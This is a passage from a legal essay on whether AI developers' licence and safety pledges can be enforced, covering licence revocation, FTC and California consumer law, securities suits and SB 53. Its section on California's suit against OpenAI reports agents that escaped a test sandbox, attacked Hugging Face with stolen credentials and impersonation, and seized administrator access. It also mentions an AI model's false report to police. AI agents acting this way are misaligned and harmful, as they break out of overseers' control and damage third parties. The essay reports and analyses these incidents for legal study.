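Vizio won one point outright. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), dated 23 December, Leal held that GPLv2 does not oblige Vizio to let people put modified software back on a working television. The license covers "scripts used to control compilation and installation", but she read this as a duty to supply code that people can change and use elsewhere. The drafters could easily have written in a right to reinstall if they had wanted one. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed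 that televisions must keep working after a change. An AI developer that promises to publish a model's weights could expect the same approach. A judge would be unlikely to find an unwritten duty to publish the training data too, however useful it would be.

An AI company could inadvertently put itself in Vizio's position by publishing a model with a note that the training code is available to anyone who asks. Such a note is much closer to an offer than Musk's post about Grok 3, because the company is asking readers to do something and stating what they will get for it. The company could still argue that an emailed request is too trivial to count as consideration.

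### Can the owner take a free license back?

Moderna withdrew its consent to the use of its patents. If the owner of free software can withdraw a license in the same way, a company could publish a model, wait for thousands of businesses to adopt it, and then cancel the license.

GPLv2 dates from 1991 and does not contain the word "irrevocable". In 2018, during a quarrel over a new code of conduct for Linux developers, some people suggested that programmers who objected to the code of conduct could withdraw permission to use their software. An anonymous contributor to the Linux mailing list, visionsofalice (2018), argued that owners can revoke a license at will if they received nothing in return for it. Eben Moglen, a law professor who had long advised on the GPL, disagreed. Under the GPL, people lose their rights if they violate its terms, and Moglen argued that an explicit termination clause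 rules out any other way of ending the license.

Software Freedom Conservancy's *GPLv2 irrevocability* agrees with Moglen. It argues that programmers may stop licensing new work but can't withdraw permission for what they have already contributed. It relies on a passage under which people who received the software keep their licenses "so long as such parties remain in full compliance". The passage supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because it appears in a clause about what happens to others when a distributor loses its own license. The drafters may not have been thinking about an owner who decides to withdraw permission.

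The argument about consideration is stronger. American courts generally treat a copyright license as irrevocable if the user has given something for it, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Asset Marketing v. Gagnon* (2008), where a company had paid a programmer for custom software. Software Freedom Conservancy's *More detail on Irrevocability of GPLv2* cites *Jacobsen* in response to the objection that users of free software give nothing. The Federal Circuit accepted in that case that complying with a license can be consideration, but it was deciding whether an owner could enforce a license, not whether he could cancel one. A company that has published its own improvements because the GPL required it has clearly given something, but someone who only runs the program has not, because GPLv2 attaches no conditions to running it.

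Estoppel may protect users who gave nothing in return for a license but relied on it. Cowan (2003), in *Problems in Open Source Licensing*, separated users who have already relied on a license from those relying on it now and those who plan to rely on it later, and thought the owner was "pretty clearly estopped" from pursuing the first group. The second group is the hard case, such as a firm that has spent a year building a product but hasn't yet sold a copy. The mailing-list post *GPL revokability* concludes that under older versions of the GPL, the answer depends on the facts and on local law. Version 3, published in 2007, settles the matter by making the permission expressly irrevocable for users who comply.

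A "perpetual" license has no end date, but it isn't necessarily "irrevocable". The owner could still argue that it has the right to end the license early, just as an employer can dismiss someone who has a permanent job.

### The Open Game License

This distinction nearly reached the courts in 2023. Wizards of the Coast publishes the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. In 2000 it released much of the game's rulebook text under the Open Game License, and other publishers built businesses on it. One of them, Paizo, based its competing game Pathfinder on the licensed text.

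In January 2023 journalists obtained a draft of a new license that would have required the largest publishers to pay royalties of up to 25% on revenue above $750,000 a year. The draft also stated that the existing license was "no longer an authorized license agreement". The existing license was "perpetual", but it did not include the word "irrevocable". It let Wizards publish updated versions and let publishers use "any authorized version". If Wizards could decide which versions were authorized, it could presumably withdraw its approval of the old one.

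The publishers had good answers. The clause about versions reads more naturally as giving them a choice than as giving Wizards a power to cancel. The termination clause applied only to publishers that broke the terms and failed to correct the problem within 30 days, so Moglen's argument about the GPL applied here too. The license granted permission "in consideration for" the publisher's agreement to the terms. Wizards had also once told publishers, in an official FAQ, that they could keep using an old version if they disliked a new one. Many publishers had relied on all this for two decades, so they also had a strong estoppel argument.

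The publishers would probably have won, at least for books already on sale. It is less clear that they could have kept publishing new books under the old terms forever. No judge had to decide, because Wizards dropped the plan before the end of the month after a furious reaction from players. It kept the old license in place and released the core rules of the current edition under a Creative Commons license that is expressly irrevocable.

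Some publishers might not have needed a license at all. Copyright protects the wording of a rulebook, but not the rules of the game.

### Apache and Llama

Developers release AI models under standard software licenses or licenses they write themselves. xAI released its first Grok model in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, a common permissive license, and OpenAI used the same license for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Meta wrote its own license for its Llama models and has revised it several times.

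| | Apache 2.0 | Llama community license |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" | Neither word, but it continues until someone ends it under its terms |
| Termination | Patent permission ends for a user who sues over patents in the work | Meta may terminate for any breach, and the user must then delete the model |
| Later versions | No clause allows changes to the terms of a released work | Each generation of models has its own license |
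| Large companies | No special terms | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission |

A user of an Apache model has little to fear from a change of mind. Like the license in *Jacobsen*, Apache 2.0 allows distribution "provided that" people keep the notices and mark their changes. A company that strips out the notices may therefore infringe copyright, but one that follows these undemanding terms can ignore a later announcement that the model is no longer open. (In American law even an irrevocable license has a limit, since individual authors can end one after thirty-five years. The rule excludes work that people create as employees, so it should seldom affect AI models.)

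The Llama license is less secure, though Meta can't cancel it at will. The agreement lasts until someone terminates it "in accordance with the terms", which provide for termination only if the user breaches the agreement or sues over intellectual property in Llama. A compliant user could make Moglen's argument with more confidence than a GPLv2 user could, because the Llama license expressly states how long it lasts.

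The greater danger is that a user breaches the license by accident. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans a long list of activities, and the policy refers them to its "most recent copy" on a website. Meta could argue that users agreed to any later version. A user would reply that the license incorporated the policy as it stood when they accepted it, and that a company can't change a contract on its own by editing a web page. Anyone who downloads a Llama model would be wise to save a dated copy of the policy.

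Not every Llama term is a condition. A company with too many users is "not authorized" to use the model until Meta agrees, which plainly limits the permission itself. But a distributor "shall" display the words "Built with Llama", which sounds more like a covenant. Under *MDY*, much of the acceptable use policy would probably be covenants too, since using a model to write fraudulent emails is not a way of copying the model. Meta could still terminate the license for such a breach, and anyone who kept copying the model afterward would have no license.

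Meta has also changed who may use new models. Starting with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its terms excluded people living in the European Union and companies based there from the license for models that handle images. Europeans who were already using Llama 3.1, which handled only text, kept their rights to it.

### What a license is worth if nobody owns the weights

All of this assumes that copyright protects a model's weights, and it may not. Copyright requires originality and, in the United States, a human author. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory because compiling it took effort but not creativity. A Llama model consists of billions of numbers that a training program calculated and nobody at Meta chose individually.

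Meta could argue that its engineers made creative choices about the data and the model's design, or that the weights are part of a computer program, which copyright can protect. A problem with the first argument is that no engineer could have predicted the weights those choices would produce. No American court appears to have settled whether copyright protects model weights.

Developers have other arguments under British and EU law. British copyright law protects some computer-generated works and treats whoever made the arrangements for them as the author, although it is uncertain whether a file of weights qualifies. EU law also protects databases that took substantial investment. But in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's highest court counted only investment in collecting existing material, not in creating new data. Training a model looks more like creating new data.

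If copyright does not protect the weights, copying them is not infringement, and the difference between conditions and covenants no longer matters. The company might still have a contract with people who accepted its terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on disc, ignored a license that banned commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license even though it assumed that copyright did not cover the listings. It added that the license would not bind someone who found the disc on the street. Other courts are less willing to enforce contracts that give the same protection as copyright. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by the website Genius, which had accused Google of copying lyrics from its site. The court held that federal copyright law displaced the claim.

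In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within days someone put them on a file-sharing network. People who downloaded that copy had not agreed to any license terms. Meta sent copyright complaints to websites that hosted the weights or helped people get them, but no court decided whether Meta held a copyright in the weights.

Weak copyright in a model makes license revocation less of a threat, because users don't need a license to copy the model if the company has no right to stop them. It also makes it harder for a developer to release a model openly while forbidding dangerous uses. The developer could enforce the ban only against people who had agreed to it, and would have to prove a loss or persuade a judge to issue an injunction. Weak copyright would make little difference to a developer using the Apache license, or to its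 users, because that license requires so little. Patents, trademarks and copyright in the accompanying code might still give the developer some control.

### Meta's retreat from open models

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which urged developers to build on Llama and explained why openness was good for Meta too. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. It said it hoped to open later versions.

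Suppose a software company chose Llama over a competitor in 2024 because it expected Meta's best models to stay open. It would have a decent case under Contreras's classification, since Meta was trying to induce developers to adopt its technology, but its chances under existing law are poor. In his letter, Zuckerberg argued for a strategy without specifying which models Meta would release, when, or on what terms. A few months earlier, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made. Meta's lawyers would ask why a careful business had ignored that. If the company won, a court would probably award it the cost of switching to another model rather than the weights of Muse Spark.

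But the company keeps the Llama models it already has. It can continue to run, adapt and distribute them as long as it follows the license. Meta could remove the files from its website without affecting that right, and others with copies could continue to distribute them on the same terms. Nobody can require Meta to fix a security flaw in an old model, provide the data it was trained on, or make another Llama.

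## When a broken pledge is a deceptive statement

Software companies that chose Llama because they expected Meta's best models to stay open can't make Meta publish another one. A regulator might have a stronger case against a company that drops a pledge, because it can argue that the company misled people. That argument doesn't require a contract or consideration, and the regulator usually doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the pledge.

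Suppose a developer announces that outside experts test each of its models before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. A judge in a contract case would ask whether the developer owed anybody the test, while a judge in a deception case would ask what people would have understood from the announcement and whether it was true. If the announcement was still on the developer's website on release day, readers would have wrongly believed that experts had tested the new model. The developer could solve this problem either by testing its models or by deleting the announcement, because the law on deception prohibits false statements about safety but doesn't require models to be safe.

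### The Federal Trade Commission and Google Buzz

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency of the United States. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and in 1983 the commission published a three-part test for deception:

1. The company has said something, left something out or done something that is likely to mislead people.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
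3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

In the late 1990s the commission began using this test against companies that broke their own privacy policies. No general federal law required those policies, so most companies had written them voluntarily, much as AI developers later wrote their first safety frameworks.

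One example is Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched inside Gmail in 2010. Google used people's email records to work out whom they knew, and made lists of those contacts public by default. Thousands of users complained, some because the lists revealed former spouses or patients. Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using information for a new purpose. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the promise was deceptive because Google had used Gmail data for Buzz without asking. The commission treated a promise about the future as a description of how Google handled people's data.

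Google settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2011 without paying anything. The settlement order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to set up a privacy program, which independent auditors would check every two years for twenty years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle the commission's allegation that it had broken the order by wrongly telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties from one that violates an order. An AI developer that settled a similar case might therefore lose little at first, but it could face large penalties if a later broken promise violated the order.

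### Applying the test to AI commitments

The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC can enforce the White House commitments of July 2023. Senior executives affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some of the companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC has long taken action against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules. Many of those cases concerned Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former programs under which American companies promised to handle European data properly.

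The commission considers the overall impression that a statement makes on an ordinary reader, so vague wording may help a company less here than in a contract case. A contract lawyer would emphasize the words "where appropriate" in the Paris Call's promise about outside evaluation, but a consumer might conclude that outsiders check the models. For the same reason, a disclaimer like Moderna's might not protect a company if the rest of the press release gave a different impression. Kelley Drye concedes, however, that most of the commission's privacy cases ended in settlements. Judges have therefore seldom had to rule on the limits of this approach.

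Materiality is a serious obstacle for many safety pledges. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with a tax return may not care whether its developer would stop training at some level of danger. The commission presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly concerns health or safety. A company could try to rebut this by arguing that consumers care whether a product is safe for them to use, while a promise to pause training protects everyone, whether or not they buy the product. The commission would have better evidence if business customers had asked about the pledge. The insurer whose risk committee chose OpenAI because of its computing-power promise would be a useful witness on materiality, even though it had trouble proving a loss, because the commission needn't prove one.

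The company might also call its pledge puffery, a statement so vague or boastful that the law assumes nobody reasonably relies on it. The lawsuit that Florida's attorney general filed against OpenAI in June 2026 illustrates the difference between vague and testable claims. PPC Land reports that OpenAI has said safety is "core to our mission" and also ran advertisements assuring parents that "always-on" protections for teenagers were built into ChatGPT. The advertising claim is harder to dismiss as puffery because, unlike the claim about OpenAI's mission, a tester could quickly check it by seeing whether the protections switch off.

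A company that changes its mind is harder to pursue. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, and the commission would probably need internal emails to prove that. Even if OpenAI's leadership later refused its safety team the promised chips, as Kahn's sources said, this doesn't show the company was insincere when it made the promise in July 2023.

Anthropic published a new policy in February 2026 that dropped its pledge to pause, so the old policy would not have misled anyone who read the new one. But the commission sometimes objects to a change of policy. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course and had promised not to share customers' personal information. The company rented the information to marketers, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old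 one. The commission called that unfair, and the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Anthropic's case differs because someone who subscribed to Claude because of the pledge can cancel, while Gateway's customers couldn't take back the information they had already handed over.

European consumer law comes closer to punishing the broken commitment itself. Under Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has said it is bound by. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. A European regulator could argue that the Seoul commitments are such a code. The companies' promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit was firm and easy to check, but it would be hard to show that a missing framework had influenced many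 purchases.

### What the commission wants to pursue

Nobody can make the FTC bring a case, and private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act. The commission doesn't appear to have acted against any developer for breaking a safety commitment. Its earlier AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. In one, DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000.

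On 1 July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement about what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the commission reasons that developers have promised users accurate and objective answers, partly through their marketing and partly by selling AI as a tool for solving problems and providing information. A developer may therefore deceive users if it secretly designs a system to pursue some other aim, such as promoting an ideology or avoiding liability under a state law. The commission gives the example of Colorado's AI law, under which developers may be liable if their customers' use of AI leads to discrimination. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception. A developer can protect itself by telling users what it is doing, but not in the fine print. The public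 had until the end of July to comment.

If the commission can infer a promise of accuracy from the nature of a chatbot, it should have little trouble with a company's written safety promise. But the proposal could also make some developers nervous about safety measures, because a developer that made its model more cautious to satisfy a state law might be accused of deception unless it told users prominently. The commission suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such conduct. An agency with these priorities seems unlikely to sue a company for skipping a safety test, although a future commission could choose differently.

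### Who can sue under state law

States have their own laws against deceptive business practices, which give them "virtually identical authority", according to Kelley Drye. California's Unfair Competition Law matters most for AI because many leading developers are headquartered there. It covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and a practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public. The state's attorney general, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue under the law for an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

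That sum adds up quickly if a judge counts every misleading message separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related false advertising law, in a case about pelvic mesh implants.

Until 2004, anybody could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents that its suppliers' workers received free meals and, on average, double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998, alleging that these statements were false but not claiming that he had lost anything himself.

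Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements, even if some were wrong, because they were part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court disagreed, 4–3, in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It treated the statements as commercial speech, which the state may regulate to prevent deception, because Nike was a business describing its own operations to potential customers. The court didn't decide whether the statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case without deciding it. Nike settled in 2003 by promising $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories.

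AI developers often make safety statements in blog posts and interviews rather than advertisements, but *Kasky* makes it hard for them to escape California's law on that ground. A company that says it tests its models in a sealed environment is describing its own operations, as Nike was. An executive's estimate of the chance that AI will end badly is an opinion about the technology in general, so it belongs much more clearly to public debate.

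Kasky couldn't bring his case today, because in November 2004 California's voters changed the law to require that private plaintiffs have lost money or property as a result of the practice. But the loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim by people who had bought locks marked "Made in U.S.A." that were partly foreign-made, because they would not have bought them without the label. A ChatGPT subscriber who could prove that she would not have paid without a particular safety promise might therefore be able to sue. She could ask for an injunction and some of her money back, but not for damages.

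### California's case against OpenAI

Attorneys general can sue without having lost anything themselves. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it. The case concerns an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI itself announced the attack on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

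According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping, and that it recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

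Bonta alleges that OpenAI told its users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products, that it monitored its models robustly, and that it tested them in "sandboxes", computing environments secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. OpenAI also allegedly gave the impression that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta calls these statements "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public" and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies.

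One of those policies was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a public safety framework. According to the summary of the complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for. This part of the case comes closest to enforcing a pledge. Most of the other statements describe what OpenAI was already doing, so the company couldn't defend them by saying it had later changed its mind.

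Bonta relies on two sets of laws, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong. He invokes the Unfair Competition Law against the allegedly misleading statements and against the agents' own methods, such as using stolen credentials and impersonating others. He also argues that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair. His other claim is for public nuisance, under sections 3479, 3480 and 3494 of California's Civil Code. A public nuisance interferes with the rights of a whole community, as when a factory pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone with a device connected to the internet.

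Bonta could conceivably have based a claim on OpenAI's earlier promises to his office. In October 2025 he allowed the company to restructure after obtaining concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The introduction to the new complaint doesn't mention that agreement, and Vinyas lists no claim for breaking it.

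The state wants an injunction against the practices it objects to and an order requiring OpenAI to "abate" the nuisance, meaning remove its cause. It also wants OpenAI to repay any money it gained through unfair competition, surrender the profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each defendant and each violation. According to Vinyas, the complaint is not very specific about what OpenAI would have to do.

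OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem since July, including by publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. Bonta also disputes the company's transparency. He served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI has handed over little except blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

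OpenAI has some reasonable defenses to a deception claim. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards may be puffery, and the company could argue that paying customers don't choose a chatbot for the quality of its sandboxes. The state could reply that customers do care about the security of a company that stores their data. The state alleges that swarms of experimental agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If that is true, assurances about monitoring were relevant to any business that had given OpenAI confidential documents.

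On the nuisance claim, a judge who found that the testing was a nuisance could order OpenAI to monitor its agents even if the company had never promised to. If Bonta won only on deception, OpenAI could argue that it need only correct its statements, though the judge might order more to prevent a repetition. California brought both claims, which suggests that deception alone may not give it everything it wants.

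### Other states, and a lawsuit against AI development itself

Attorneys general had already been threatening OpenAI for months. On 3 August, fifteen of them, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told Sam Altman in a letter that the company "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the kind of internal test that had led to the attack. The letter has no legal force of its own, and although it describes dangerous conduct in detail, it doesn't identify a specific false statement.

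Several of these states, including Texas, have since sued. Florida had already sued before the attack. Its Attorney General is using the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and, according to Digital Policy Alert, asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Eight states filed lawsuits on 14 October. As Vinyas notes, most of these cases treat the escaped agents mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT's users, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims. The states also disagree about the remedy. Some want OpenAI to disclose incidents, and others want it to stop developing or evaluating new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards.

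On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The four nonprofits are seeking an injunction but no money.

The opening pages of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* focus on the danger of the technology and hardly mention broken pledges. The nonprofits list incidents such as a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police, then declare that "Defendants must be stopped". The companies' own statements are central to their argument, but whereas Bonta argues that OpenAI's reassurances were false, the nonprofits argue that the companies' warnings are true. These warnings include the roughly 25% chance that Dario Amodei gives to AI going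 "really, really badly". The nonprofits argue that it is unfair to keep building something its makers consider so dangerous, so a company could lose this case even if it had kept all its safety pledges.

Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they have lost money or property. They may be able to, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled in a dispute between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff and resources to deal with an unfair practice. The cost of the lawsuit alone is not enough. It would be much harder to persuade a judge to stop an industry's main activity because it is "unfair", a word that California's courts have struggled to define.

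### What shareholders can claim

Investors can also sue if a company misleads them about safety. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that she lost money when the truth came out. *Basic v. Levinson* established that she usually doesn't have to prove she read the statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, can sue too.

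The securities rule behind Moderna's disclaimer dates from 1995, when Congress gave listed companies a safe harbor because shareholders kept suing over forecasts that turned out wrong. The safe harbor protects forward-looking statements only against lawsuits by private investors. Even if a company attached no warnings, those investors lose unless they prove it knew the statement was false.

A promise to test future models is probably forward-looking, but a company's statement that it tests its current models describes the present. If that statement is false, a warning about the future would not correct it.

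Investors who sue over a company's ethical promises have often lost. Hewlett-Packard publicized its code of conduct after a spying scandal in 2006. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation concluded that he had broken the code by concealing a relationship with a contractor, and the share price fell. The Ninth Circuit rejected the shareholders' lawsuit in 2017. The judges called the code "inherently aspirational" and thought that publishing it was not a claim that everyone at the company followed it. Listed companies effectively have to publish such codes, so a ruling for the shareholders would have turned almost any misconduct by an executive into securities fraud.

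The Second Circuit took a similar view in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), where investors sued over a health insurer's statements that it took legal compliance seriously. The court called some of the statements a textbook example of puffery.

AI developers will no doubt compare their safety frameworks to these codes. The comparison works for statements of principle but is less convincing for a framework that names a particular threshold and safeguard. Such a framework is closer to the safety claims made by Massey Energy, a coal company. In April 2010, an explosion at a Massey mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Massey had told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average, and had published its injury rate to prove it. Shareholders alleged that the rate was false. A federal judge refused to dismiss their lawsuit as a complaint about puffery, and the company that had bought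 Massey later settled for $265 million.

But shareholders will seldom complain about a broken safety pledge unless something goes badly wrong. A developer that skips an expensive test saves money, and one that abandons a promise to pause may sell its next model sooner, so the share price may well rise. Even when investors win, the money goes to them, not to the people the pledge was meant to protect.

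### How Anthropic described safety to investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published the registration statement for its initial public offering (IPO). This document, called an S-1, describes the company and the risks of buying its shares. The law is stricter about IPOs than about ordinary company announcements. If an S-1 contains a false statement about something important, people who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that it knew the statement was false. The safe harbor of 1995 also doesn't cover IPOs. Anthropic can still argue that specific warnings kept its predictions from misleading anyone, a defense that judges developed before 1995, but it has good reason to write cautiously.

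The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company indicates it will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess its models from inside the company. But it won't adopt the rest of its plan to "pace the frontier" (slow the development of the most capable AI) unless the whole industry does so. According to Mowshowitz, it also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build their successors. An investor who bought shares expecting Anthropic to slow down on its own could hardly claim that the company had misled her.

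Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company. If he is right, the more interesting legal risk is that shareholders will feel misled when Anthropic spends more on safety than they expected. Anthropic could then point to whatever it had told them about its mission.

People who own no shares can also use a company's warnings to investors as evidence. Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic amended its S-1. Platkin LLP cites a passage in the amended version where Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Anthropic presumably included the warning to protect itself from its shareholders, and the nonprofits used it as evidence that its business is dangerous. A regulator could similarly compare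 a company's prospectus with its public pledges. If a developer told the public that it would never release a model it couldn't control, but told investors that competition might force it to, the regulator would have a good argument that the public statement was deceptive.

A warning also does not protect a company that describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered a flaw that had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts on its social network Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not mention the flaw in its next quarterly report and told investors that its list of risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and the Ninth Circuit allowed their claim to go ahead in 2021. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. An AI company might face the same kind of claim if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape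 from a test environment when it knew that they already had.

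## Laws that turn published safety policies into duties

Consumer law doesn't require a company to make safety pledges, and a company can usually avoid a deception claim by withdrawing a pledge before breaking it. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to have a safety policy. California can also penalize a developer for not following its own policy, even if no customer read it.

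Under the California law, SB 53, each company writes its own safety rules and the state enforces them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test some models for safety before releasing them. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

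### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier" models, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich parent company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no revenue. But a well-funded start-up without revenue could train an equally powerful model and not have to publish a safety framework.

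A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover promises to protect teenagers' mental health or to publish a model's weights.

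The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses only internally. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A framework under which the company consults outsiders whenever its chief scientist thinks this useful would probably meet the requirement on outside assessors. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets developers design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise. They add that California still has to settle how detailed a framework must be, among other questions.

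Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, but the company releases a model after three days. The promise would probably not be enforceable as a contract because nobody gave anything in return for it, and a regulator might struggle to show that it mattered to consumers. Under SB 53, however, the state only has to prove that the company didn't follow its framework.

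With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow the framework. If it falsely claimed there that it had completed the promised testing, it would commit a second violation, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The ban also covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could violate it in a blog post or an interview. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The text provides no such defense for a developer that failed to follow its own framework because it honestly misread it.

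The developer could avoid all this by rewriting the framework first. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with "a justification". No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The developer could therefore cut the testing period to three days on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change and its justification weeks later. The state could object that the developer still had to follow the old framework on Tuesday because that was the published version. A cautious company would avoid this dispute by publishing the change before the release.

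### Who can enforce it

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't specify whether a developer that skips ten promised tests on one model has committed one violation or ten. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no penalty under it.

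SB 53 doesn't provide for an injunction ordering a developer to follow its framework. The attorney general might get one under the Unfair Competition Law, whose ban on "unlawful" practices lets courts enforce duties in other statutes. SB 53's text in AGORA leaves remedies under existing law intact. A customer who lost money because of a violation might also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, since the SB 53 clause that reserves enforcement for the attorney general concerns the penalty. The developer would argue that the legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce these frameworks. No court appears to have decided the question.

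A developer may not punish staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents for telling the attorney general that it has violated the law, or make them sign a contract that prevents them from doing so. If it does, they can sue for an injunction and recover their lawyers' fees. These protections are important because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company followed its framework, and staff can be penalized for speaking out. Staff who left OpenAI in 2024, for example, risked losing their shares if they criticized the company.

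### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

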